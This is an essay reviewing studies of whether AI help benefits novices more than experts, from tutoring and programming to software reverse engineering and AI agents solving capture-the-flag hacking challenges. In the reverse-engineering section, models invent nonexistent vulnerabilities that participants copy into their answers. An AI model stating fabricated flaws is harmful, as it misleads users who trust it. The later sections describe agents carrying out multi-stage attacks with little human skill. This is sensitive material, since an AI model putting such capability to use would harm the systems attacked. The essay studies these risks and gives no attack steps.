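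*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tutor at Harvard that was closer to a carefully edited textbook than to an ordinary chatbot. In the trial, 194 physics students studied one topic with the tutor and another in a class where they solved problems together and got feedback from instructors. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. KQED reported that Kestin had given the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, and had instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. So the tutor's steps came largely from an expert, who chose them for these students. The trial shows how much good guidance can do when a machine delivers it, but it provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots.

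Contractor and Reyes tested an ordinary chatbot. They gave undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about a subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The first figure may be too high, because students with access to AI broke the test rules more often. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the later gain narrowly missed statistical significance.

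How the students used the chatbot seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later, writing alone, they did slightly worse than the controls. Students who used it for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay but kept most of their advantage on the knowledge test. The first group had fewer than ten students, and they chose to use ChatGPT that way, so they may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

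Contractor and Reyes review six experiments that provide better evidence. In each, researchers steered some learners away from asking AI for finished work. In four, the steered learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no detectable difference. Across 14 studies of AI and learning, AI produced an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so the harm in Bastani and colleagues' trial, though real, is not typical.

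Beginners can also do poorly with too little guidance. Fan reviews a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received AI feedback. Students who were told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect. Novices often could not act on the reflective prompts. This fits the classroom finding that beginners need explicit steps, although revising work is a weaker outcome than learning from it.

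### What programmers did with explanations

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied working programmers, whose situation is closer to that of an adult with a technical task to finish. They asked 52 regular Python users to complete two exercises with an unfamiliar software library. Half had an assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. The assisted group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the others in 25, a difference that could easily be chance. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work.

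In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant had saved a significant amount of time, and 90% of the people with it finished both exercises, compared with 60% of those without. Shen and Tamkin saw in the screen recordings that people without the assistant were struggling with ordinary Python syntax, which had nothing to do with the new library. They added syntax hints to the exercises for the main study, and most of the assistant's time advantage disappeared. The pilot was tiny, but the contrast suggests that the assistant had helped mainly by filling small gaps in basic knowledge, which a few printed hints could do just as well.

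The recordings also give a rough idea of how much time explanations take. The four people who only asked the assistant for code and pasted it in were fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. If the difference is real, understanding the work took less than three extra minutes. For someone who only needs the exercise done once, even those minutes are wasted, and a solution without an explanation is better.

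Shen and Tamkin found lower quiz scores with AI at every level of programming experience. This is not evidence for or against an expertise reversal, because all the participants were new to the library and were therefore novices in Kalyuga's narrow sense. Only four participants had less than four years of programming experience.

Few AI trials have grouped learners by how much they already knew about the task. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, mentions the expertise reversal effect as a possible reason why AI helped slightly more with solving problems than with acquiring knowledge. That difference was not significant, and it compares types of task rather than types of learner. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, AI raised scores in the middle of the range and left the lowest and highest roughly unchanged. This would fit the suggestion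 that people with some knowledge gain most, but these were final scores, which depend on more than what students knew beforehand.

### Who gains at work

Workplace studies compare novices and experts more often, and many have found skill-levelling, meaning that the gap between weak and strong performers narrows when both use AI. In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond looked at about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. With an AI assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues on average. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* reports a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents and very little gain for the most experienced.

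Consultants show a similar pattern. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes an experiment with 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group in which those who had performed below average improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those above average by 17%. The percentages are relative to different baselines, but the weaker group also gained more in absolute terms unless the stronger group's baseline was more than two and a half times as high.

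Levelling fits what the teaching research would predict, but it could also have a simpler cause, which is that people copy the model's answers. Suppose a model's answer would score 80 out of 100 and everybody hands it in unchanged. A person who would have scored 40 alone gains 40 points, one who would have scored 75 gains 5, and one who would have scored 95 loses 15. These changes don't involve learning, working memory or schemas. The studies cannot separate the two explanations because they did not vary how much the model explained.

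AI advice can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Shen and Tamkin cite a trial in which small-business owners in Kenya received business advice from GPT-4. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those who were struggling did worse. Unlike a task with an answer to copy, business advice requires owners to choose which suggestions suit their business and carry them out, and the successful owners were probably better at both.

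A trial tested 133 patent lawyers with AI and later without it. Junior lawyers gained most while they had the AI over three months, according to the newsletter The Signal. On the later test without it, senior lawyers outperformed their control group by 0.45 standard deviations, while some juniors did better than before and others worse. The lawyers also received training in using AI for drafting, according to Autor's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, so what the seniors retained may have come from the training, the tool or both. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a general business problem, and Contractor and Reyes report that people with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up without AI. Patent drafting requires far more specialised knowledge, which may be why the junior lawyers could not build on the AI's help.

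METR ran the trial that people most often cite as evidence that AI doesn't help experts. In early 2025, it gave 16 experienced developers tasks from their own open-source projects and let them use AI tools on only some of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, as the software developer Willison noted, but believed it had made them faster.

Newer tools have probably reversed that result. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and in the raw data AI made returning developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, according to *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026). METR (2026) does not trust these figures, mainly because many developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Bowley (2026) therefore warns in *METR's developer productivity research* against quoting the 18% as a finding. The developers who declined are probably those whom AI helps most,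 so the true speed-up is likely to be larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially.

The two METR experiments provide little evidence about redundant explanations. The developers mostly wanted code, not lessons about projects they knew well, and Shen and Tamkin mention distraction while waiting for the AI's code as one possible cause of the original slowdown. But the change between the two experiments shows how quickly a result about experts can become outdated, since an expert who gains nothing from a model's explanations may gain a great deal once the model can do the work.

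Expertise seems to matter again with AI agents. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users who appeared to be novices reached verified success in about 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those who appeared to be intermediate or expert. But nobody knows how often the same people would have succeeded without the agent. The novices may still have gained more if they would almost always have failed alone and the experts would often have succeeded.

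### Five predictions

For people who use AI on dangerous tasks, the teaching research and its limits lead to five predictions.

1. Novices gain more than experts where the steps are correct. This follows from the theory, because a correct solution partly replaces the schema a novice lacks. Copying would give the same result, so a larger gain for novices would not by itself confirm the theory. The prediction is about points gained on short tasks, since on long ones the expert can gain more.

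2. Experts gain little, or lose time, on text they do not need. This also follows from the theory. It should hold for problems an expert finds routine, but not for those at the edge of their knowledge.

3. The novices' advantage shrinks where the steps contain errors they cannot spot. This comes from a limit of the teaching research, in which the examples were nearly always correct or carried a label that marked the mistake. An expert can throw out a bad step. A novice may follow it, especially if the model sounds certain. The effect should be strongest on tasks where a mistake shows up late, since quick feedback lets a novice go back and ask again.

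4. Gains are largest at the start of a task. This follows from the theory, since guidance helps most before people have formed schemas, and they form them as they work. People in the control group learn too, so the gap between the groups should narrow over time. A gap that kept widening would count against the prediction. That could happen if people without AI got stuck early and never recovered.

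5. Gains are small where the skill is physical or perceptual. This comes from another limit, because the worked-example experiments taught people to solve problems on paper or on a screen, and reading a correct step does not train the hand or the eye. Surgical training offers a partial counterexample. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of simulated surgery, with 268 participants, and finds that AI tutoring slightly improved expert-rated skill compared with teaching by an expert. The evidence is of low certainty, and trainees with the AI reported more extraneous load. These were also tutoring systems for surgical simulators. A chatbot that knows only what users type about their own technique should help less.

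## Reverse engineering software: 24 novices and 24 experts

In *Decompiling the synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested novices and experts, with and without AI, on software reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. They also recorded what help people asked for and what they did next, which gives some clues about why the gains differed.

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, with names such as "check_password" that show what each part is for. A compiler turns this into machine instructions, usually discarding the names and comments. A decompiler turns the instructions back into something like source code, but with made-up names such as "v4", so the reader still has to work out what each part does.

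Defenders reverse engineer malware to learn what it does, and they look for weaknesses in closed-source products. Attackers look for the same weaknesses to exploit them. Software pirates also use reverse engineering to get around licence checks, according to EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the study.

### The experiment

Each of the 48 participants studied two small programs, a server and an encrypted file manager, to work out how someone could read a protected file in each. Both programs had 26 functions (self-contained pieces of code that each do one job) and fewer than 500 lines. The researchers gave each person AI help on one of the two programs, chosen at random.

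With the AI on, participants could click on a function and ask for a summary, a better name for it or better names for its variables. They could also ask whether the function was a well-known algorithm, what a library function did, or whether the code contained a vulnerability. For anything else, they could type a question into a chat box. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released around the same time.

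Participants could read the code but could not run the programs or use a debugger. Afterwards they wrote up their solution, and two researchers independently graded it from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific facts about the program, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. The main measure, the understanding rate, was the score divided by the minutes spent. In total, the researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the AI.

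Participants classified themselves as novices or experts. The experts reported six years of experience on average and the novices two, so the novices were not complete beginners. The researchers recruited people who already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken courses in malware analysis. Someone who has never seen decompiled code might gain much less.

The experts did perform better, averaging 4.79 against the novices' 3.12. Basque and colleagues present these as scores without AI, but they match the averages over all sessions, with and without it, so the size of the experts' lead without AI is uncertain.

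### Who understood more per minute

With AI, the novices' understanding rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, or by about 98% before rounding. That is roughly two extra points per hour. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$), with an effect size of 0.38 on a measure called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(\text{rate with AI is higher}) - P(\text{rate without AI is higher})$$

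The probabilities are for one session with AI and one without, both picked at random. A delta of 0.38 means the session with AI would have the higher rate about 69% of the time, if there are no ties.

The experts' average rate rose slightly, but not significantly. Novices with AI no longer differed significantly from experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

This fits the prediction that novices gain more, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Basque and colleagues tested each group separately and report no test of whether novices gained more than experts. With 24 sessions on each side, Cliff's delta has a margin of error of about 0.33, so a small observed gain among experts could reflect a true gain as large as the novices'. The researchers also used tests designed for separate groups of people. Comparing each participant's two sessions directly would probably have been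 more precise.

The study also does not establish that novices with AI were as good as experts. In *Humans vs. Machines*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out that a test for differences cannot show that two groups are the same. The novices' results varied very widely. Five of the ten people with the highest understanding rates with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten with the lowest. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02.

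Because the researchers counted incomplete solutions as well as complete ones, a high rate can also come from a poor solution. Someone who earns two points in 25 minutes has the same rate as someone who earns six in 75, but only the second understands most of the program, as an attacker usually needs to.

The grading may also have favoured novices with AI. Across the two programs, five of the fourteen facts that earned points were the names of standard algorithms. The AI gave suitable names to 85% of the functions that implemented well-known algorithms, compared with 66% for people. (Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, probably a typo for 0.04.) A novice could copy an algorithm's name from the AI and earn a point that an expert would often have earned anyway. Some of the narrowing of the gap between novices and experts could therefore come from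 copying, without novices understanding the program any better.

### Summaries, names and chat

The researchers randomised access to the AI but let participants choose which features to use, so the results for individual features are only correlations.

| Type of help | Requests | Link with understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a function | 625 | Higher rate when people then renamed or relabelled parts of the function themselves |
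| Rename a function | 328 | No clear link |
| Rename variables | 287 | Higher rate when people then renamed the function themselves |
| Explain a library function | 84 | No clear link |
| Identify a known algorithm | 84 | No clear link |
| Free chat | 75 | No clear link |
| Find vulnerabilities | 34 | Lower score |

Summaries were the most popular feature and seemed to help most. After getting a summary, participants renamed the function themselves 154 times in total, and people who did this more tended to have higher understanding rates (a correlation of 0.40). The example in Basque and colleagues' slides is a single sentence stating that a function decrypts one block of data with a particular standard algorithm. It replaces a dozen lines of unfamiliar arithmetic with one idea, much as a schema would.

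But such a summary is hardly a step-by-step explanation, because it tells the reader what the code does without showing how to work that out. The study therefore tests whether AI help benefits novices more than experts, but it provides little evidence about whether step-by-step explanations do.

People with higher scores also added more names and comments by hand, but the number the AI added did not rise with scores. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces people to decide what a function does. People may also have added more names because they already understood the functions, which made them easier to name.

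In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment on ordinary programming, people found more planted faults in code they had written than in code they had produced with a language model. They were also faster, taking about two minutes instead of two and a half. This supports the idea that doing the work oneself helps, although much of the advantage came from remembering the code.

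Better names alone may do little to help people understand decompiled code. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 students and professionals short pieces of decompiled code, some with names and types from a specialised AI model. The additions made no significant difference to how accurately or quickly participants answered questions, though participants still preferred the AI's variable names. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), the least experienced of 12 people seemed to benefit most from an AI decompiler. That finding calls for caution because it rests on votes for the most helpful output, and the first study suggests that people can prefer output that doesn't improve their performance.

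The timing of requests fits the prediction that help matters most at the start. Nine of the ten best performers with AI usually made all their requests about a function the first time they looked at it. The worst performers asked roughly twice as many questions per function as the best. However, people who understand a function at once have no reason to ask about it again later, so early requests may be a sign of success as well as a cause.

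People who often used language models for reverse engineering made fewer requests, about 20 per program compared with 35, but their understanding was not detectably better. All the participants had at least some experience with these tools, so the finding may not apply to people who have never used them.

### False leads

Participants who asked the AI to find vulnerabilities more frequently tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.35). Those who were already stuck may have been more likely to ask, so the correlation does not prove that the AI's answers lowered their scores.

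Three cases provide more direct evidence. The AI described a nonexistent flaw to three participants who asked about vulnerabilities in the server, and all three included it in their write-ups. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions where the AI had placed the flaw. According to the slides, all three submitted an incorrect solution early.

The researchers detected only these three fabrications in 1,517 responses, but they found them by reading the write-ups, so they would have missed false claims that participants rejected. One expert described such a claim, about a different type of flaw.

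EURECOM's summary gives a much higher figure, with people pursuing false ideas from the AI in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 write-ups contained some misunderstanding, and ten came from people working without AI. AI therefore made no difference to how many write-ups contained mistakes, although it may have changed the type of mistake.

It is unclear how well expertise protected people. According to EURECOM, experts often followed false leads and were among those most affected, but Basque and colleagues do not report how many of the three people with fabricated flaws were experts. Another expert admitted relying too much on the AI and missing important details. The prediction that experts can discard bad steps may not hold when checking a step is slow.

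Yang and colleagues found a clearer example of people trusting a wrong label. In one question, the AI had swapped the labels for two inputs to a function. Almost everyone who saw the code without these labels matched the inputs correctly, but nearly half of those who saw the labels got it wrong. Those who avoided the mistake had checked how the code used each input. A few seconds of reading could expose this error, whereas disproving a suspected vulnerability can mean tracing data through much of a program.

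### Why the experts gained so little

The experts used the AI almost as much as the novices did, making 728 requests to the novices' 789. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that it let them understand functions faster.

The main reason here is probably not that experts lost time on text they did not need, as the teaching research suggests they might have. The summaries could be as short as one sentence, and one expert described them as "low effort" to read. The quoted complaint about long text came from a novice, who disliked the large blocks of library documentation that the AI inserted into the code.

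Experts' times on individual functions also count against this explanation. AI made a significant difference on six functions. Four contained standard algorithms, and experts finished these more than twice as fast with AI. The other two contained code specific to the program, and experts took at least three times as long on them with AI. If redundant AI explanations were the problem, experts should have lost time on the familiar algorithms. Decompiled code makes even a familiar algorithm hard to recognise, so a sentence naming it can save an expert work.

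A ceiling on the task is also an unlikely explanation for most experts, who averaged less than five points out of eight, and the understanding rate has no maximum, since people can always finish faster. But a ceiling may have affected the very best. Doria and colleagues looked again at the ten participants with the highest understanding rates on each program, leaving out the extra point for a full solution. These participants averaged 6.7 out of 7 on the server, which left almost no room to improve, and 5.5 on the file manager.

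Checking the AI's answers probably took up some of the time. EURECOM reports that experts often had to verify or discard them. It compares this with METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The records show how long a person looked at a function and how often they returned to it, but not whether they were checking the AI's answer or studying the code. With AI, experts returned to one of the program-specific functions up to 14 times more often. They may have been correcting a misleading summary or using time saved elsewhere to study a difficult function.

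EURECOM's account favours the second possibility. The AI sped up work on the recognisable parts, and experts spent the time they saved on the unusual parts, where the AI was less useful. On functions without a standard algorithm, the AI chose the right name 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If that account is right, the experts' results were flat because of the limits of 2024 and 2025 models, and could change as models improve. Under the teaching theory, the problem comes from what experts already know, so better models alone would not remove it.

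Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving some experts summaries that specialists had already checked, and telling the experts so. If those experts became much faster, checking time would probably explain the original result. If they still gained nothing, redundancy or a lack of useful content would be more plausible.

### Larger programs and newer models

The programs in the study were short, and nobody had disguised the code, as malware authors often do. Even in these programs, the AI seemed less useful on longer functions. On functions longer than the median, the best performers made about half as many requests as the worst. But professionals can usually run a program to test a suspected flaw, so false leads might hurt them less than they hurt the participants, who could only read the code.

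The AI help in the study is also out of date. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine models working as agents, with no human help. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored 6.6 to 6.8 out of 7 on the server and 6.0 to 6.2 on the file manager. The researchers ruled out any of the three being more than one point worse than the ten best people. The agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the experts in the original study averaged more than an hour. Some of the models finished training after the programs became public, so they may have seen the source code.

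A novice who can run one of these agents could get an analysis of a small program about as complete as a top expert's without understanding the code. Larger programs may still require more skill from the user. The strong agents tended to collect code from all over a program and rarely went back to it, which works only if the model can handle all that code at once. Even a model with room for a million tokens (short pieces of text) could not fit the full decompiled code of 39% of the Windows applications that Doria and colleagues sampled, compared with only 2% of Linux system programs.

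Some experts have already changed how they work. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, Basque describes a recent qualifying round for a major hacking contest in which his team left the decompiler entirely to their coding agents. Each person supervised several agents, suggesting approaches and rejecting attempts that didn't work. The agents still got stuck on the harder tasks, and Basque writes that an expert's skill at redirecting them is hard to measure or improve.

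## Chatbots and agents on offensive security challenges

Understanding a program is only one part of breaking into a system. RAND tested longer, complete attacks with several stages for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people for three capture-the-flag challenges, in which players hack a practice system and prove they have succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. Half of the participants could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

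RAND divided participants into novices and technical participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the trial focused on attackers below the level of expert offensive researchers. It therefore compares beginners with people of intermediate skill and cannot show whether a chatbot helps or hinders experts.

### Small gains and many failures

AI sped up novices more than technical participants. It also raised novices' completion rate on the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for technical participants. These results suggest that AI narrows the performance gap between the two groups, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

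A rough calculation suggests the trial was too small to reliably show which tier gained more from AI. If the tiers were equally large, each of the four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI) had about 39 people. With completion rates near 50%, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points for each tier's gain and about 31 for the difference between the two gains, which was 13 points. RAND would have needed roughly 1,850 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points.

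The two harder challenges are even less useful for comparing the tiers, because almost nobody finished them, with or without AI. A chatbot may still have helped people get further, but completion rates don't measure partial progress. The models also slowed down half of the people who had AI by refusing some of their requests.

Counting completed steps can reveal differences between groups even when every participant fails the full task. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used this measure with 38 novices on eight simple offensive tasks. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code. Participants given code written by mid-2025 models got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second, task-by-task comparison also favored the group with model-written code, but the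 difference was not statistically significant.

Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. That figure may be too high, because if the researchers ranked people by their results without AI, some of the low scorers had just had a bad day and would have improved anyway. The result supports the prediction that novices gain more, but it doesn't show that explanations were the reason, because the help consisted of working code.

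### Onboarding and execution

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift to describe this. Onboarding uplift gets people started and keeps them going, through some combination of basic skills and motivation. Execution uplift makes them better at every stage.

A chatbot that helps with only one stage of an attack can produce almost the same completion rate as one that helps a little with every stage. In an invented five-stage attack, a novice without AI has a 40% chance of passing the first stage and an 80% chance of passing each later one. One chatbot raises only the first chance, to 70%. Another raises every chance by an eighth, to 45% for the first stage and 90% for each later one. The table shows how many novices would get past each stage.

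| Stage passed | Without AI | Help at the start only | Help at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | 32% | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 26% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| 5 | 16% | 29% | 30% |

With help at the start, the gap over the control group shrinks from 30 points after the first stage to 12 after the last. With help at every stage, it grows from 5 points to 13. The chatbots look equally useful only in the last row. RAND's result looks more like the shrinking gap, which the teaching research also predicts.

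Onboarding uplift resembles the benefit of a worked example, because a chatbot that suggests a sensible first step also spares a beginner from searching through many possible actions. But RAND's definition includes motivation too. A person who keeps going because the chatbot is encouraging or early success is enjoyable may not have learned anything about the structure of the problem.

Help might also seem to fade for a statistical reason. AI gets some weaker novices past the first question, which only the stronger ones pass without it. Comparisons at later questions are therefore between strong novices without AI and a more mixed group with it, which makes the AI look less useful at those stages than it is. The evidence about later stages is also thin, because few novices got far into the harder challenges.

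*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a study of one computer science student who attempted hacking challenges with an early AI agent over almost a year. She had about six years of vocational experience with computer systems but had never attempted a hacking contest. Beforehand, she found the prospect overwhelming because she did not know "how and where to start". The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke problems into small steps, which she said reduced the mental load, especially early on.

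She solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. One took her seven hours and 19 attempts, while surveyed people who had tried the same challenges averaged under two hours and about four attempts. She gave up on the fifth after ten hours and 20 attempts. She tried many approaches quickly, but often could not tell which were promising. This resembles onboarding uplift without much execution uplift. However, she was also one of the study's two authors, and her account of her mental load is the main evidence for how the agent helped.

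### The same challenges with an agent

RAND repeated its three challenges a few months later with an AI agent, as reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, and all three together cost less than $20. Participants in the original trial had up to eight hours, and almost all of them failed the harder challenges.

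The researchers put no real security knowledge into their prompts and had to step in only occasionally, when a process had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond both novices and fairly technical people in 2025. Installation may still put some people off, but a chatbot can help with that too.

RAND did not give the agent to novices, so the repeat is not an uplift trial. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a stalled process, whereas a beginner might have given up or interfered at the wrong moment. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. The change from almost universal failure to complete success is so large that these factors seem unlikely to explain all of it.

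The repeat changed both the model and the way people used it. A university contest separates the two better, because people and agents worked on the same new challenges in the same period. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, recorded how 41 participants used an AI assistant over 24 hours. They also gave the challenges to 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models, which worked without human help. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96 to run. Picking the best of 12 overstates how well the agents did overall, but the more advanced ones generally beat most of the human teams.

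The assistant's usefulness was often limited by the people using it. According to Tang and colleagues, participants with more security knowledge gave the assistant precise technical details, while novices wrote vague prompts and then repeated them, hoping for a better answer. Agents that wrote their own prompts avoided this problem. A few participants with little or no security knowledge used the assistant to learn missing concepts and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. As the contest went on, though, many teams stopped working through problems with the assistant and handed it whole tasks.

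Tang and colleagues suggest that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge, because some people with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise scored well. But they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved many has probably learned some security from them. They also classed only three people in the sample as security experts.

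### When the user no longer needs the steps

A person has to carry out what a chatbot explains. The user reads a step, understands enough of it to act, notices what happened and reports back. All of the teaching research concerns this process.

An agent that carries out the steps itself removes most of that process. The agent needs something like an expert's schema, but the user doesn't, and nobody has to read an explanation, so the expertise reversal effect has little influence. Novices may still gain more than experts, but only because they could do less before, as when people copy a chatbot's answer unchanged. Both tiers had failed RAND's harder challenges, so they would gain about the same there.

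An unskilled attacker can also get further by paying for a longer run. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

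Agents have improved greatly since RAND's repeat. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The network had no active defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

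### Competition teams

The largest comparison of people with and without agents seems to show that experts gain most. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a three-day competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams were human-only. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams.

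Those two figures measure speed. They compare the median times of teams that solved each challenge, according to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. The share of challenges solved shows the opposite pattern.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only | Speed with AI, relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
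| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI therefore helped weaker teams most in solving more challenges, and stronger teams most in solving them quickly. Both trends arise partly because the number of solves had a maximum and speed did not. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, so no AI-assisted team could have solved more, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

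The speed figures for weaker teams are also uncertain. The company's briefing puts AI-assisted teams 43% ahead in speed across all teams that solved anything. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The figures could differ in this way if one is a median, the other is a mean, and a few teams took very long. Weak teams that finish only because of AI also lower the AI group's average speed.

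The 3.2 figure depends on the averaging method. For each challenge, the company divided the AI-assisted solve rate by the human-only rate, then averaged the ratios. Suppose human-only teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 1% of the time, and AI-assisted teams solve them 50% and 5% of the time. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams solve only about a third more challenges in total. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports average solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

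Part of the remaining gap comes from teams that solved nothing, which made up 27% of the AI-assisted teams and 54% of the human-only ones. Agents may have provided large onboarding uplift by getting people past a first challenge that would have defeated them. The difference could equally be due to commitment, because teams chose whether to use AI, and anyone who connects an agent to a competition platform is probably more serious and more technical than the average entrant.

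Hack The Box also identified "elite" teams by their competition results, with any AI help included, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent would count as elite. Comparing the top AI-assisted teams with the top human-only teams therefore doesn't measure how much a skilled team gains from AI. For that, the company would have needed to test skill beforehand and assign the agents at random. If the company ranked the AI-assisted teams separately, their top 5% was also only six teams.

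Hack The Box concludes that companies should train their staff and keep their experts. This may be right, but Hack The Box sells security training, so a finding that skill no longer mattered would have hurt its business.

In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, the top teams were more likely to register AI agents. The company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one account registered to an agent, as did 16 of the next 75 and 21 teams outside the top 100. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the teams that might have needed help mostly did not bring any. Hack The Box acknowledges that this association does not prove that agents caused the better results. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, though people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

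### When expertise still adds something

The RAND repeat and the competition are easier to reconcile if experts can rescue an agent that gets stuck. Let $a$ be the chance that the agent succeeds alone, and $r$ the chance that a user turns a failed attempt into a success. A person's chance of succeeding with the agent is then

$$a + (1 - a)\,r$$

If novices cannot rescue the agent at all, experts gain more percentage points than novices whenever

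$$(1 - a)\,r > b_{\text{expert}} - b_{\text{novice}}$$

where $b$ is each person's chance of success without AI. The left side is what the expert adds to the agent, and the right side is the lead the expert already had.

Suppose experts can rescue 40% of failed attempts:

| Challenge | Agent alone | Novice, without → with agent | Expert, without → with agent | Gain in points, novice / expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
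| Easier | 60% | 5% → 60% | 50% → 76% | 55 / 26 |
| Harder | 10% | 0% → 10% | 20% → 46% | 10 / 26 |

These invented numbers show why a study's result depends on how difficult its tasks are for the agent. Novices gain more when the agent usually succeeds alone, and experts gain more when it often fails. As agents improve, $1 - a$ shrinks and experts have fewer failures to fix, so a given challenge tends to move from the second row towards the first. The formula leaves out speed, the choice of target and the ability to supervise several agents at once, all of which could still favour experts.

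Records of real misuse suggest that skill already matters less than one might expect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score ($r = 0.28$), accounting for about 8% of its variation.

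The score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people could have done without Claude. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts that Anthropic had caught and had enough information about, so the sample may underrepresent skilled attackers who are better at avoiding notice. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but people who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores, which counts against the idea that agents have changed everything.

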